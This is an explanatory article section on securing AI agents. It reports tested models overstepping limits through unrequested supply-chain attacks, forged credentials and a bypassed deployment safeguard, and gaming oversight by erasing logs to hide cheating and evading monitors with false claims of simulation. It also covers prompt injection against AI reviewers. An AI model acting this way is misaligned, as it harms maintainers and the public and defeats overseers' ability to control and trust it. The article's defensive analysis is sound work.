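### AISI's tests on the live internet and in simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident, but it had deliberately given the agents live internet access. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI notes that the prompt had named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not.

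Willison describes a case from AISI's technical report in which an agent submitted code containing hidden instructions to a software project. A second agent then pretended to have reviewed the code.

On 28 September AISI published a test of this kind of behaviour in simulation. GPT-6 Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. When it then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

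Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes attacks in which the model wrote malicious code for another project, invented contributors, and used them to make harmless contributions and post supportive comments. The simulated reviewer then approved the code, so comparing the project's release with its approved source would have shown no difference.

The 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary work. The model started the test with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have led it to try something more drastic. AISI also warns that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

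Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports results from another simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. In one of the 34 cases, Astra changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. At Astra's overall rate, a company that gave agents 500 similar tasks a day would have a serious case about every three days. Most would not involve a release, but the company would need a way to find the ones that did.

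### A separate identity for each agent

OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for the package store. When several agents share a credential, the store's own records can't show which one made a change. Compare two log entries for the same event, both invented:

```
shared identity      14:02  build-bot    published refund-tools 2.1
separate identity    14:02  agent-0417   published refund-tools 2.1
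                            started by:  Mara
                            task:        correct the date format in emails
```

The first entry looks routine. The second shows that the agent's task had nothing to do with publishing, so a program can raise an alarm and the retailer knows whom to ask.

Some coding agents list themselves as co-authors on commits. This helps reviewers, but anyone can type or delete that line. A signature made with a short-lived key issued to one agent for one task is much better evidence of which agent made the commit.

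Agents can also create or forge identities. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and agents used a stolen signing key to forge administrator credentials that the store accepted. The retailer should therefore keep the system that issues identities out of its agents' reach, compare its accounts with the list that people have approved, and investigate any that aren't on it.

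### Logs that agents cannot edit

OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Some might have succeeded if the only record had been a file in the agent's own workspace.

The retailer can record every command and network connection from outside the agent's environment and send the records to a separate service. The agent's identity should have no access to that service. If the service works like a transparency log, later deletions will be noticeable.

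Putting the log on another server in the same network may not be enough. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrator control of part of a simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model's median run cost $168. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security staff were watching and a router was misconfigured. Even so, the retailer should give the log service separate administrators and credentials that don't work anywhere else.

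Complete logs are also useless until someone examines them. Anthropic had a full record of the Mythos 5 run but learned of the attack only from its July review. That review used an AI agent to search the records and missed a group of runs. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among those runs.

The company then searched about 481 million records in two stages. A first scan selected 9.2 million records (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to estimate how many incidents the first scan might have missed.

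### Release rights and unrequested publishing

Cline's bug-sorting agent read text from strangers and ran on infrastructure that could affect a release. Limiting its GitHub permissions did not isolate it from the release process, because the workflows shared a cache. An agent that reads outside text should share no credentials, cache or machine with the release process. Cline removed the agent and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It says future automation of this kind will be able to read but not run commands.

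The retailer's refund agent reads customers' messages, any of which could contain instructions, so it should not have permission to edit its own prompt, its tools or the $100 limit.

The retailer can also keep a list of releases that people have requested and compare it with the registry every minute. This would have flagged Cline 2.3.0 almost immediately, but not Mythos 5's package, which appeared under a new name from a new account. To catch that, the operator has to watch the agent's outgoing connections and raise an alarm whenever the agent opens an account or uploads anything to a public registry.

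Often only the agent's operator can see the problem. The company running Astra can see that one agent is creating all the accounts, but a maintainer who receives a contribution from one of Astra's invented developers sees a plausible stranger with some supportive comments.

In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An agent that asks to publish something should get either a refusal or a named person's approval of that exact file.

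### AI reviewers can be manipulated too

Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, so companies increasingly use another model to review them. The early evidence is encouraging. OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on recorded runs from the Hugging Face incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents. Both companies tested their own products on attacks they already knew about, so the results may overstate how well the products work.

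A language model reviewer can also follow instructions in the material it reads, as Cline's bug-sorting agent could. The hidden instructions in the contribution Willison describes would threaten such a reviewer.

A reviewer can also go wrong without any planted instruction. Monitors that Anthropic tested for detecting sabotage or reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written repeatedly that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. OpenAI reports that models like Astra could evade monitors of this kind, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. A reviewer that sees only the agent's actions has less evidence, but the agent can't persuade it with a false explanation.

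How much a manipulated reviewer matters depends on what the company lets it decide. Suppose a person misses 20% of malicious changes, an AI reviewer misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Arrangement | Missed when the AI reviewer works | Missed when an attacker controls its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviewer replaces the person | 10% | 100% |
| Both review every change, and either can block it | 2% | 20% |

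In the second arrangement, if an attacker fools the AI reviewer, the retailer is no worse off than with the person alone. But people may read less carefully once a model has approved a change, which would raise the 20%. To check for this, the retailer can occasionally submit a harmless change that looks malicious and contains hidden instructions telling the AI reviewer to approve it, then record who notices.
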